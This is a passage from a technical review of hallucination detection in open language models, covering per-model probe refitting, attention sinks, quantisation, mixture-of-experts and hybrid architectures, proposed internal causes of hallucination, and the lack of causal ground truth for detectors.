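Researchers can train a new detector for each model with the same method, instead of reusing one trained on another model. This has worked on most of the open models they have tried. But the best settings, such as the layer, attention heads and threshold, differ between models, so refitting requires labeled answers for choosing them as well as for training the classifier.

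### Layer and token position

Lee and colleagues got their best results from layer 14 in Llama-3.1-8B, layer 16 in Mistral-7B and layer 18 in Qwen2.5-7B. Qwen has 28 layers and the other two have 32, so these layers are 44%, 50% and 64% of the way up. Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, fitted linear probes on the chat versions of these models. The datasets included FEVER, a set of claims that Wikipedia supports or refutes. The best layers were similar:

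| Model | Lee and colleagues | Aiersilan, TruthfulQA | Aiersilan, HaluEval | Aiersilan, FEVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14 | 13 | 15 | 17 |
| Mistral-7B | 16 | 16 | 18 | 14 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18 | 19 | 19 | 20 |

For each model, the two studies differ by at most three layers, so the useful region seems to depend more on the model than on the dataset. The exact layer is less certain, because Aiersilan chose it by its score on about 80 test examples. Aiersilan estimates that using one fixed layer per model would lower AUROC by at most 0.02.

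The middle layer is a reasonable default. In Lee and colleagues' tests, its average AUROC was only 0.011 below the best layer's, while the last layer's was 0.034 below. Rathmayr and colleagues found a larger gap between the last layer and the best, from 0.054 to 0.078, in the four observers they tested on RAGTruth. The observers' best layers were 50% to 58% of the way up. The search covered only the upper half of each model, and Llama's best layer was the lowest one tried, so a lower layer may be better.

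The choice of token made a bigger difference. In all four observers, averaging over the response worked best, followed by the second-to-last token. The last token before the response was barely better than guessing, at 0.522 to 0.524. The best choice of token therefore carried over between models, but it may not carry over between tasks. RAGTruth has six responses to each prompt, and an observer's hidden state just before the response is identical for all six, so it cannot separate sound responses from hallucinated ones. When a model answers each question only once, the same position can be useful, as it was for Mrykhin and Malykh's detector.

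### Heads and attention sinks

Detectors based on attention have to learn which heads matter in each model. Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, built a detector called SinkProbe around attention sinks. These are tokens that absorb a lot of attention while carrying little content, such as the marker that starts the text. For each head, SinkProbe computes the average attention that token *i* receives from the later tokens in a text of length *T*:

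$$s_i = \frac{1}{T-i}\sum_{u=i}^{T} A_{u,i}$$

Here *A* is the weight that token *u* gives to token *i*. SinkProbe keeps the largest few scores from each head and feeds them to a logistic regression. With a penalty that sets most of the regression's coefficients to zero, only 1% to 4% of the scores remained. The number varied with the data as well as the model. For Llama-3.2-3B, the regression kept 38 of 6,720 scores on one set of mathematics problems and 228 on another.

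A selection like this does not reliably identify "hallucination heads", because many features carry overlapping information and the regression can select any of them. Lee and colleagues found the same problem with the individual numbers in a hidden state. About 5% of the numbers were enough to recover 98.3% of the full AUROC, but when they picked the top 20 on different parts of the data, only four appeared every time.

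Sinks also complicate scores that treat attention to the prompt as use of the source text. Suppose a head gives 80% of its weight to the prompt. If the start marker absorbs 70%, only 10% reaches the source, but the lookback ratio is the same as if the source had received all 80%. The effect of attention also depends on the value vector, the content a head copies from a token. A weight of 0.7 on a value vector of length 0.1 contributes less to the head's output than a weight of 0.3 on one of length 1. Binkowski and colleagues report that SinkProbe tended to favor sinks with large value vectors, though not in every layer. This is a correlation, and they did not test whether changing the sinks would change the answers.

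The researchers refitted SinkProbe and several rival detectors on four models and seven datasets. SinkProbe had the highest AUROC in 23 of the 28 combinations, although most of its leads were smaller than the variation between test folds. The ranking also changed between two models of the same family. On one set of mathematics problems, a detector that uses each token's attention to itself beat SinkProbe on Llama-3.2-3B (AUROC 0.809 to 0.757) but lost to it on Llama-3.1-8B (0.825 to 0.879).

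### Precision, penalties and thresholds

Open models usually store each weight as a 16-bit number. Quantisation rounds the weights to fewer bits, often four, to save memory. The rounding slightly changes every hidden state. If a hidden state changes by *e*, a linear probe's total changes by *w* · *e*. If that amount is the same for every answer, some scores may cross the threshold, but their ranking stays the same. AUROC depends only on the ranking, so it falls only if the amount varies between answers.

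Rathmayr and colleagues lost between 0.02 and 0.16 in AUROC when they accidentally fitted and tested probes at different precisions. One possible reason is that their method divides each number in the hidden state by its standard deviation. A rounding error of 0.02 hardly matters if the standard deviation is 1, but it amounts to two standard deviations if the standard deviation is 0.01. Changing the hardware while keeping the precision the same had no measurable effect.

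Fitting the probe on the quantised model avoids the mismatch. Aiersilan did this with 4-bit models on a graphics card with 8 GB of memory, and the linear probes reached AUROCs of 0.904 to 0.998 on TruthfulQA, HaluEval and FEVER. All the answers came from the datasets, which makes detection easier. Aiersilan calls the results comparable to those at full precision, based on Azaria and Mitchell's 2023 experiments, which used older models and different sentences. The study therefore shows that a probe can work well on 4-bit activations, but it does not measure how quantisation affects detection. Quantisation can also fail outright, as when the 4-bit version of Qwen3-32B produced invalid numbers in four layers on TruthfulQA and Hussain and Kantarcioglu had to repeat the run with 8 bits.

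The length of the hidden state affects how much regularisation a probe needs. In Rathmayr and colleagues' tests, overfitting made larger models look like worse observers. When the probe used the whole hidden state, scores fell from 0.851 on Qwen2.5-3B to 0.801 on the 14B model. After the researchers shortened every hidden state to 512 numbers, the 14B model scored highest.

Each refit also needs a new threshold, because changes that improve the ranking can shift the scores. When Rathmayr and colleagues used a stronger penalty in the probe they had combined with a text classifier, AUROC rose by 0.003, but F1 at the usual threshold of 0.5 fell by 0.011. They had expected this, since a strong penalty pulls all probabilities toward 0.5.

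### Twelve models compared

Hussain and Kantarcioglu refitted three supervised probes on twelve models, using 4-bit versions except in the repeated run on Qwen3-32B. Across the three probes, AUROC ranged from 0.77 to 0.94 on HaluBench and from 0.59 to 0.87 on TruthfulQA. The table gives the results for their version of SAPLMA, a logistic regression on one layer that they chose by cross-validation:

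| Model | TruthfulQA | HaluBench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.656 | 0.824 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.751 | 0.911 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-70B | 0.729 | 0.865 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.874 | 0.885 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.671 | 0.894 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.706 | 0.855 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B | 0.711 | 0.792 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0.677 | 0.893 |
| Mistral-24B | 0.705 | 0.900 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.634 | 0.895 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.655 | 0.935 |
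| Phi-4-mini | 0.703 | 0.891 |

No model is easy to probe on every dataset. Gemma-3-12B has the highest score on HaluBench but one of the lowest on TruthfulQA. Both datasets supply the answers, so the scores in the table measure how well each model's hidden states separate correct from incorrect answers in the same text, not how easy it would be to detect the model's own mistakes.

Training matters even when the architecture stays the same. DeepSeek-R1-Llama-70B is Llama-3.3-70B with further training on examples of step-by-step reasoning, and its scores are 0.022 lower on TruthfulQA and 0.046 lower on HaluBench. The TruthfulQA difference is smaller than the margin of error for a single score, which is about 0.025 either way.

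On TruthfulQA, the larger model scores higher within the Llama, Qwen3 and Gemma families, but on HaluBench, Qwen3-32B scores lower than Qwen3-8B. Lee and colleagues found a steadier trend in 25 models on their paired examples, with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.91 for models under 2 billion parameters and close to 0.98 for Llama-3.1-70B. The effect of size can also depend on the detector. In *Hallucination Detection with the Internal Layers of LLMs*, Preiß (2025) refitted two versions of one design on eight models. One version performed about equally well on all of them, while the other, which compared layers by cosine similarity, got worse with larger models and with more unbalanced labels.

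Differences between model families are harder to explain. Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B are almost the same size, yet Qwen scores 0.123 higher on TruthfulQA and 0.026 lower on HaluBench. The two models differ in training data as well as design, so these gaps cannot be attributed to architecture.

The choice of probe can matter as much as the choice of model. On TruthfulQA with Qwen3-32B, the three probes scored 0.671 (DRIFT), 0.706 and 0.817. DRIFT always uses hidden states from 60% to 85% of the way up the model. That range excludes the best layers Lee and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, so a fixed rule like this may work less well on some models.

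### Different attention patterns in different models

In *Detecting Hallucination in LLMs*, Jalilifard, Rocha and colleagues (2026) tested whether attention changes in the same way when different models hallucinate. They collected answers to TruthfulQA and to NQ-Open, a set of real Google queries, and had GPT-4 label them. In Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, attention was more spread out in hallucinated answers, and most heads gave less weight to the current token, though this second change was less clear. In Phi-4 and Qwen3-32B, the spread hardly changed, but most heads gave more weight to the current token. A fixed rule that treats spread-out attention as a warning sign would therefore suit only Llama and Mistral.

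A refitted classifier can adapt to these differences. Jalilifard and colleagues' classifier averaged 0.815 on Llama, 0.831 on Phi-4, 0.788 on Mistral and 0.784 on Qwen across both datasets and two sampling temperatures. They report a significant drop for Qwen and suggest that its explicit reasoning may be responsible, but its average is only 0.004 below Mistral's. Adding self-attention to the features raised Phi-4's average by about 0.01 and did not change Llama's.

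The study cannot show why the patterns differ, because Phi-4 and Qwen3-32B are larger than the other two models and were trained differently. The researchers also could not distinguish harmful attention bottlenecks from ordinary attention sinks.

Grouped-query attention cannot explain the split by itself, because all four models use it. Several heads share one set of keys and values, but each computes its own queries. Each head therefore still has its own attention weights, which detectors can use as before, although heads that share keys will probably have more similar weights. ReDeEP did about equally well on Llama-2-7B, which does not share keys and values, and on Llama-3-8B, which does, but the two models differ in so many other ways that the effect of sharing is unclear.

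Sliding-window attention, which limits a head to the most recent tokens, should affect some scores more directly. In Gemma 3, five out of six layers have a window of 1,024 tokens. Once an answer is longer than that, the heads in those layers cannot attend to the prompt, so their lookback ratio is 0 even if the answer is faithful. This follows from the design, but tests on short questions would miss it because the whole text fits in the window. Hidden-state probes should be less affected because the remaining layers can still bring in information from the prompt. Gemma-3-12B's HaluBench score shows that such probes can work on a model with sliding windows, at least on that dataset.

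### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model replaces each feed-forward block with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. Ordinary probes still work on such models. Mixtral-8x7B, which has this design, scored close to the average of the twelve models on both datasets.

Fonseca, Rodrigues and Romano (2026), in *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals*, also used the router's activations. One of their signals is router entropy:

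$$H = -\sum_i g_i \log g_i$$

Here *g* is the probability that the router assigns to each expert. The entropy is high when the router has no clear preference, which the researchers expected to indicate missing knowledge. Their detector, InnerExpert, combines this entropy with other signals from the experts, hidden states and attention. They trained it on questions about news from 2024 and 2025, and tested it on news from the first half of 2026 and on four other datasets. Another language model labeled the answers by checking for incorrect or unsupported content.

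| Method | OLMoE-1B-7B | Gemma-4-26B |
|---|---|---|
| Router entropy | 0.565 | 0.327 |
| Expert entropy | 0.613 | 0.884 |
| Spread of hidden states | 0.817 | 0.722 |
| Perplexity | 0.172 | 0.608 |
| Semantic Energy (sampling) | 0.866 | 0.475 |
| HaluNet (trained, no router signals) | 0.851 | 0.901 |
| InnerExpert (trained) | 0.882 | 0.912 |

The first five methods need no training on labels, and their scores differ greatly between the two models. Router entropy tends to rank answers in the wrong order on Gemma, as perplexity does on OLMoE. Unlike a formula with a fixed sign, a trained classifier can learn to reverse such a signal for each model, which may be why the two trained detectors do well on both. InnerExpert's lead over HaluNet is only 0.031 on OLMoE and 0.011 on Gemma, so the router signals add little to what hidden states and output probabilities provide. Several of InnerExpert's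 signals accumulate over the answer, so differences in answer length may explain part of the variation between models.

### Hybrid models

Hybrid models use ordinary attention in only some of their layers. *Beyond K/V Caches* (2026) describes the Qwen3.5 models, whose full-attention layers store keys and values for every earlier token, while their linear-attention layers summarise the earlier text in a fixed-size matrix. The linear-attention layers do not compute the usual weights over earlier tokens, so a lookback ratio or sink score has no direct equivalent there. According to *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026), 16 of Qwen3.8-27B's 64 layers use full attention, and an attention-based detector is limited to those.

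Even in those 16 layers, the weights may give an incomplete picture. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) found that in hybrid models, full attention retrieves information, but linear attention helps build the query that determines what full attention retrieves. If the query is wrong, a head could attend sharply to the wrong tokens, and a detector that looks for scattered attention would miss the error. This is an inference from how the models work, not a measured failure of a detector.

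Every layer of a hybrid model still has hidden states, so probes can still be trained on them, but the best layer to probe may depend on more than its depth. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) examines 12 hybrid models and describes extremely large activations whose positions follow the arrangement of attention layers.

The AUROC of Shi and colleagues' OmniProbe was about as high on Qwen3.5-4B, which belongs to a hybrid family, as on the other vision-language models. This shows that a hybrid's hidden states can support detection, at least after OmniProbe has converted them to resemble another model's. Lookback Lens, ReDeEP and SinkProbe were all developed on models with ordinary attention throughout, so their published scores are little evidence of how well they would work on hybrids. They could not work at all on a pure state-space model such as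 Mamba, which has no attention weights.

### Which models the tests cover

The main studies that refitted detectors cover these models:

| Study | Models | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | 25 | 0.5–70 billion |
| Hussain and Kantarcioglu | 12 | 3.8–72 billion |
| Binkowski and colleagues | 4 | 3–12 billion |
| Jalilifard and colleagues | 4 | 7–32 billion |
| Rathmayr and colleagues | 4 observers | 3–14 billion |
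| Aiersilan | 3 | 7–8 billion |
| Fonseca and colleagues | 2 | 7–26 billion |

All of these models have open weights, and most of the tests used English text. The strongest closed models are missing because only their developers have access to the activations. Outside researchers can run a closed model's text through an observer, as Rathmayr and colleagues did with responses from GPT-4, but they cannot test a probe on the closed model itself.

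Lee and colleagues found that detection was easier in larger models, but they caution that they have not tested this trend on models with 400 billion parameters or more. The trend also comes from prepared answers. For text that models wrote themselves, Obeso and colleagues found that larger models made better detectors but that larger models' errors were harder to detect. Both effects would apply to a probe on a very large model.

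## Internal mechanisms proposed as causes of hallucination

A probe can predict errors from activations that don't cause those errors. To look for causes, researchers change activations while a model runs and check whether the output changes. They can remove a component (ablation), replace a hidden state with one from another run (patching), or add a chosen vector to the activations (steering).

This work has produced four main accounts of hallucination. The first is that the model recognizes a name but lacks the fact in question. The second is that knowledge stored in the weights overrides a source text. The third is that a small set of neurons pushes the model to answer. The fourth is that the model recalls a false association by the same process as a true one, which would leave little difference for a detector to find.

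### Familiar and unfamiliar names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, asked Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. The researchers then used sparse autoencoders, which approximate a hidden state *x* as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

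$$x \approx b + \sum_j a_j d_j$$

A feature consists of a direction, *d*, and a measure of how active that direction is, *a*. The researchers compared how often each feature was active on known and unknown names. Some features separated the two groups for all four types of entity, and the ones that did so best were in the middle layers.

Take two of their questions, "When was the player LeBron James born?" and "When was the player Wilson Brown born?", where Wilson Brown is an invented player:

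1. Early attention heads gather the parts of each name at its last token, "James" or "Brown".
2. By the middle layers, a known-entity feature is active for LeBron James and an unknown-entity feature for Wilson Brown.
3. The later heads that extract attributes, as in the Beats Music example, give more weight to known names than to unknown ones.
4. The chat version of the model refuses to answer about Wilson Brown, saying it lacks the information.

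When the researchers strengthened the known-entity feature, the model made up an answer about Wilson Brown. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature made it refuse to answer a question about a famous player and reduced the later heads' attention to the name.

The evidence is stronger for refusal than for hallucination. In 100 questions about unknown entities, steering Gemma 2 2B with the unknown-entity feature raised refusals to almost 100%, but steering with the known-entity feature reduced them only slightly. The added vectors were also about twice as long as the hidden state, which put the model far outside its normal range. Editing the weights so that no component could write to the unknown-entity direction was a gentler and more convincing test, and it reduced refusals sharply. The model had previously got every attribute of these entities wrong, so most of the answers it gave instead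 of refusing were probably false.

Ferrando and colleagues found similar but weaker effects in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, so the mechanism is not limited to one model family. They found the features in base models, before any chatbot training, which suggests that later training connected an existing familiarity signal to refusal. The features seem only weakly connected to the model's statements about its own knowledge. When asked whether it was sure it knew an unknown entity, Gemma 2 2B was still more likely to answer "yes", and steering changed this only a little.

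A model can also recognise a name without knowing a particular fact about it. In a separate test that excluded refusals, the researchers looked for features that distinguished right answers from wrong ones before the model answered. The best feature in an earlier Gemma chat model had an AUROC of 0.732. It was also active on ordinary text about undisclosed or unknown information, such as a fire whose cause was still under investigation.

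### When familiarity switches off a refusal

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced circuits, or chains of connected features, in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. According to a review of the study, a default circuit treats names as unfamiliar and leads the model to decline to answer. For a famous name such as Michael Jordan, known-entity features inhibit this circuit, so the model answers. An invented name doesn't activate those features, so the model declines.

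The mechanism can fail when the model recognizes a person's name but has little other information about them. For example, the name of the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy may be familiar enough to switch off the refusal even if the model lacks the fact that the user wants. The model then generates an unsupported answer. A detector that measures familiarity would miss this error because the name is familiar.

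According to *Seven Mental*, a collection of research summaries, the researchers tested their findings by suppressing and injecting features, but the tracing method gave satisfying insight on only about 25% of prompts. The circuit may therefore be one of several mechanisms that lead a model to refuse or guess.

Default refusal is also not universal. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) asked a panel of models about people and projects of varying fame. Some models often declined to answer about obscure names, while others always produced a confident biography. The latter may still have familiarity features that aren't connected to refusal, as Gemma's base model apparently does.

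### Source text against stored knowledge

When the prompt includes documents, a false answer may come from knowledge stored in the model's weights rather than from the documents. ReDeEP, a detector from Sun and colleagues, is based on this idea. They compared hallucinated answers with cases where the model already knew the truth, and found that in those cases the copying heads used the documents more accurately and the feed-forward blocks added less stored knowledge.

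This fits their account, but both measurements might simply reflect difficulty, since questions that a model can answer from memory are probably easier. "Context against memory" is also a slightly misleading description, because having the right fact in memory was associated with better use of the documents.

Sun and colleagues built an intervention on the same idea, called AARF ("Add Attention Reduce FFN"). It increases the contribution of copying heads and reduces that of the feed-forward blocks while the model generates text. Because AARF changes both at once, a drop in hallucinations could not show which change caused it.

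Attention weights alone cannot show what causes a hallucination. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews experiments in which very different attention patterns gave identical predictions, and others in which removing heavily weighted tokens had little effect. Removing attention heads is a better test, but models often have redundant heads. When researchers removed the 144 heads in the language model BERT one at a time, most removals had little effect.

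Removing attention heads one at a time can make important heads look unimportant. If two heads both copy "Apple" from a document and either one is enough to produce the right answer, removing either changes nothing, but removing both causes an error. Setting a head's output to zero can also make the head look more important than it is, because this can create activations that never occur in normal use, and a wrong answer may only reflect general damage. Some researchers replace the output with its average over a dataset to reduce this problem.

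Sun and colleagues ran their main tests only on Llama models, so the results provide little evidence about other model families. Many models may have an attention head that copies from context, even if that head is not the usual reason their output departs from the context.

### Neurons that predict hallucination

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, searched for causes at a smaller scale. A neuron here is one of the numbers inside a feed-forward block, before the block's last matrix turns them into its output. The researchers measured how much of the output each neuron accounts for:

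$$\text{CETT}_j = \frac{\lVert z_j w_j \rVert}{\lVert h \rVert}$$

Here *z* is the neuron's activation, *w* is the vector it adds to the output per unit of activation, and *h* is the block's whole output.

One study sampled ten answers to each trivia question and kept 1,000 questions that the model always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong. A sparse logistic regression then selected neurons that were more active on the words of false answers. These "H-Neurons" made up less than 0.1% of all neurons in each of six models from the Mistral, Gemma and Llama families.

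Detectors using only these neurons classified 70% to 84% of new trivia answers correctly, compared with 56% to 68% for detectors using the same number of random neurons. On biomedical questions, they classified 66% to 76% correctly, compared with 53% to 67% for random neurons. On questions about invented things, their accuracy ranged from 97% with Llama-3.3-70B to 43% with Llama-3.1-8B, which was lower than the accuracy with random neurons.

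The choice of training questions may explain part of this success. Questions that a model always gets right are probably about better-known subjects than those it always gets wrong, so the neurons could be responding to how obscure the subject is, much like Ferrando and colleagues' familiarity features.

Later studies confirm that such neurons predict errors, but not that they are special. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the search on Gemma 3 4B and its medical version, MedGemma. Detectors using two to nine neurons had AUROCs of 0.955 and 0.974 on biomedical questions, 0.735 and 0.811 on trivia, and 0.612 and 0.628 on questions from web searches.

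But 19 of the 22 neurons the method selected in Gemma were strongly correlated with neurons it did not select, so its choice among them was partly arbitrary, as was SinkProbe's choice of attention heads. Resampling the training data often changed the selection, and no neuron was selected for all three datasets. A selected neuron may therefore represent a large group of correlated neurons.

Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, found that detectors also performed worse outside the domain they were trained on. Across five models and six domains, the average AUROC was 0.783 within a domain and 0.563 when a detector was tested on a different one. In Cavus and colleagues' study, by contrast, detectors scored between 0.626 and 0.868 on question sets they had not been trained on.

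The choice of tasks may explain much of this difference. Cavus and colleagues used only factual questions, while Vaddi and Vaddi included financial sentiment, moral judgments and finding security flaws in code. On such tasks, a model may make most of its errors by giving one answer too often, so a classifier can learn to recognise that answer instead of the error. This could also explain why a detector trained on code scored only 0.210 on moral judgments in one model. Vaddi and Vaddi interpret such scores as evidence of conflicting hallucination mechanisms.

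Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Readable but Not Controllable*, went further and argued that the signal is spread over the whole layer. In four models answering medical questions, 500 random neurons did almost as well as the best probe. But the study pooled four datasets with very different error rates. Meditron-7B, for example, got 74% of questions wrong on one dataset and 5% on another. The published counts make it possible to work out how well a rule would do if it ranked answers only by their dataset's error rate:

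| Model | Best probe | 500 random neurons | Dataset alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral-7B | 0.808 | 0.807 | 0.72 |
| Meditron-7B | 0.796 | 0.789 | 0.77 |
| PMC-LLaMA-7B | 0.767 | 0.763 | 0.76 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.863 | 0.859 | 0.67 |

For Meditron and PMC-LLaMA, a detector could get nearly the full score just by recognising which dataset a question came from. When the researchers trained and tested detectors only on the largest dataset, medical licensing questions, the detectors for these two models scored 0.582 and 0.586. Random neurons may do so well partly because almost any few hundred neurons can identify the type of question. Llama's results are better evidence of an error signal spread across many neurons, since its detector scored 0.785 on the licensing questions alone.

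### What happens when researchers silence the neurons

Gao and colleagues multiplied these neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3 and measured "over-compliance", the tendency to go along with a prompt at the expense of truth or safety. Their tests included questions with false premises, misleading documents, users who disputed a correct answer, and harmful requests. Compliance generally rose with the factor in all six models, although not always steadily. The study did not directly test whether switching them off reduces errors, as it should if the neurons cause false answers.

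Other researchers measured factual accuracy. Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, had Qwen2.5-32B write academic references from memory and found separate neurons for errors in titles, authors, years, venues and DOIs (the permanent identifiers of papers). The table compares their results with those of Cavus and colleagues:

| Model and task | Accuracy before | Selected neurons off | Random neurons off |
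|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, trivia | 49.6% | 47.2% | 48.2% |
| MedGemma 4B, biomedical | 48.6% | 47.7% | 50.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, titles | 76.3% | 82.8% | 59.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, authors | 17.5% | 23.7% | 15.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, years | 48.5% | 46.5% | 40.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, venues | 41.2% | 35.1% | 35.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, DOIs | 54.6% | 55.2% | 49.1% |

In both Gemma models, accuracy fell by a small but statistically significant amount. Cavus and colleagues take this as support for the causal claim, but the account predicts higher accuracy, so the drop shows at most that the neurons affect answers. In MedGemma, intervening on random neurons also changed accuracy more than intervening on the selected ones, and in the opposite direction.

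The Qwen results look better, but each condition covered only about 100 references. The gains for titles and authors were about six references each, which could easily be chance. The effects were also not very specific to the targeted field. Silencing the neurons for years raised author accuracy to 23.2%, almost as much as silencing the neurons for authors, while year accuracy fell slightly. Making the title neurons four times as active cut title accuracy to 4.7%, but it also reduced accuracy for every other field, and the study ran its random control only for silencing.

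Two more studies found no clear effect. Vaddi and Vaddi silenced the neurons in three models, and the hallucination rate rose by 0.19 percentage points, which chance could easily explain. Vankadaru and colleagues compared targeted steering with controls in 16 combinations of model and dataset and found no significant differences. Some of these tests included fewer than 50 hallucinated answers, so they could have missed a real effect.

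These results don't necessarily contradict Gao and colleagues. Making a model less compliant won't supply a fact it lacks, but might lead it to output "I don't know" instead of a false answer. Cavus and colleagues counted refusals as incorrect, so their accuracy figures would not show this improvement. A fairer test would count false answers, correct answers and refusals separately. So far, evidence from three model families indicates that a few neurons can predict errors and influence compliance, but not that they cause factual hallucinations.

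### False answers from ordinary recall

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues that when a model gives a wrong answer based on a real association with a familiar subject, the error arises through the same process as correct recall. For example, a model might complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" instead of "Honolulu" because Obama has strong links to Chicago.

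Researchers gave Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B 12,293 prompts based on facts from Wikidata. For each wrong answer, they blocked attention to the subject's name and measured how much the model's predictions changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they called the error an "associated" hallucination. They called the other errors "unassociated" because those answers depended less on the subject, such as a plausible city given as the birthplace of someone the model has no information about. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones.

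The similarity between correct answers and associated errors partly follows from this definition, because the researchers selected those errors for their strong reliance on the subject. Further interventions provide more independent evidence. When the researchers corrupted the hidden states at the subject's name or at the last token, the effects followed a similar pattern across layers for correct answers and associated errors, and were much weaker for unassociated errors. At layer 25, the last-token states of unassociated errors still resembled one another, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.5, compared with about 0.2 for correct answers and associated errors.

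Detectors had much more trouble with associated errors:

| Detector input | Llama, associated | Llama, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state of the subject | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Hidden state of the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Answer probability | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |

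The researchers also trained Llama to refuse questions. After training on unassociated errors, it refused 82% of new questions that had produced unassociated errors but only 28% of those that had produced associated errors. It also refused 29.5% of questions it had previously answered correctly. After training on associated errors, it refused only 33% of new questions of the same kind.

Associated errors made up about 1% of Llama's wrong answers about the least popular subjects, but the published shares imply about 29% for the most popular. People probably ask about popular subjects more often, so a test set full of obscure subjects could make a detector look more useful than it is.

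*When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) supports the idea that learned associations can override safeguards. It varied how strongly the training data linked certain patterns to answers. As the link grew stronger, models refused fewer questions about unknown individuals and made up answers instead, so a familiar pattern can apparently suppress refusal as a familiar name does.

### Why probes can still succeed

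If associated errors look like correct recall, it may seem odd that many probes have AUROCs near 0.9. But a test set usually mixes both kinds of error. When a detector scores all errors against the same correct answers, its overall AUROC is a weighted average:

$$A = w A_{\text{associated}} + (1-w) A_{\text{unassociated}}$$

Here *w* is the share of errors that are associated, which was 16% for Llama. With the last-token scores from the table, this gives 0.16 × 0.69 + 0.84 × 0.93, or about 0.89. This estimate is optimistic because the two scores come from separately trained probes, and training on both kinds of error together reduced performance on unassociated errors to about 0.8. Still, it shows that a detector can have a high overall score and be poor at finding the errors that look most like knowledge.

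An AUROC of 0.69 is well above chance, so the evidence does not support the strongest version of the account, that associated errors leave no trace at all. A better probe might find a stronger signal, since the last-token probe used only the final layer, which other studies found to be worse than the middle layers, and had just 2,000 training examples.

How much evidence of a hallucination a detector can find in a model's activations should depend on what else the model has learned. If it has stored both Honolulu and Chicago as possible birthplaces for the same person, the conflict might be visible in its hidden states. The title of *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) refers to a related case, "Why LLMs Hallucinate Answers They Can Decode". But if a model learned a false birthplace from its training data in exactly the way it learned true ones, and has no conflicting information, nothing in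 its activations would mark the answer as false. A detector would need outside evidence or a second model that had learned the correct fact.

Some hallucinations are easier to detect than others for the same reason. Invented names and answers about obscure people often arise when the model has little information to recall, which can affect its hidden states in a consistent way. *HalluSAE* (2026) reports sparse features that correspond to particular kinds of error, such as confusing two entities or shifting a number, so other errors may also have recognisable patterns. To learn whether a probe detects more than missing knowledge, researchers would need to test it only on familiar subjects, comparing correct answers with false ones that rely just as strongly on the subject.

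## Why detectors lack causal ground truth

Researchers train detectors on labels that record whether an answer was wrong, not what inside the model caused the error. Changing activations while a model runs can provide some of that causal information, but nobody has yet used this information to build a dataset for training or testing detectors.

### Outcome labels and causal labels

An outcome label records whether an answer was false or unsupported. It depends only on the answer and the standard for judging it. Suppose two models answer that Sony owns Beats Music. One has stored the wrong company, and the other has stored the right one but failed to extract it. Both answers get the same label despite their different causes.

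A causal label records which internal component or state produced the error. To be exact, it has to name a place *s* in one model's computation, such as an attention head at a particular layer and token, and a replacement value that would have made the answer sound. If *y* is 1 for a hallucinated answer and 0 for a sound one, the label asserts that

$$y(x) = 1 \quad\text{and}\quad y\big(x \mid h_s \rightarrow h'_s\big) = 0$$

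where *x* is the prompt, *h* is the original state and *h′* is the replacement. The replacement has to be part of the label because a head may look responsible when researchers set its output to zero but not when they set it to its average. The place also has to be informative. Copying the whole top-layer state from a run that answers "Apple" would correct the Sony answer whatever had gone wrong, so it identifies no particular fault.

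Three claims about a hidden state are easy to confuse:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The state predicts the error | A good AUROC on new examples |
| The model uses the state | Changing the state alters the output more than random changes of the same size |
| Changing the state would have prevented the error | A specified change makes wrong answers right and leaves sound ones alone |

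An internal state can predict errors even if the model doesn't use it, and changing a state that the model does use may not correct the answer. Even a successful correction doesn't prove that the state caused the error, because a strong enough push toward the correct answer in a late layer could hide a failure in an earlier one. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026), a review of 116 works, similarly treats a representation that predicts truth as a candidate place to intervene and says that claims about the effect of changing it need separate evidence.

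### What accuracy can and cannot establish

The argument that detectors lack causal ground truth has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Training on outcome labels rewards any feature that correlates with the label.
2. A feature that is not on the causal path to the error can stop predicting it when conditions change.
3. No standard dataset records which state caused a given error.
4. Therefore, accuracy on one dataset cannot show that a detector tracks the cause.

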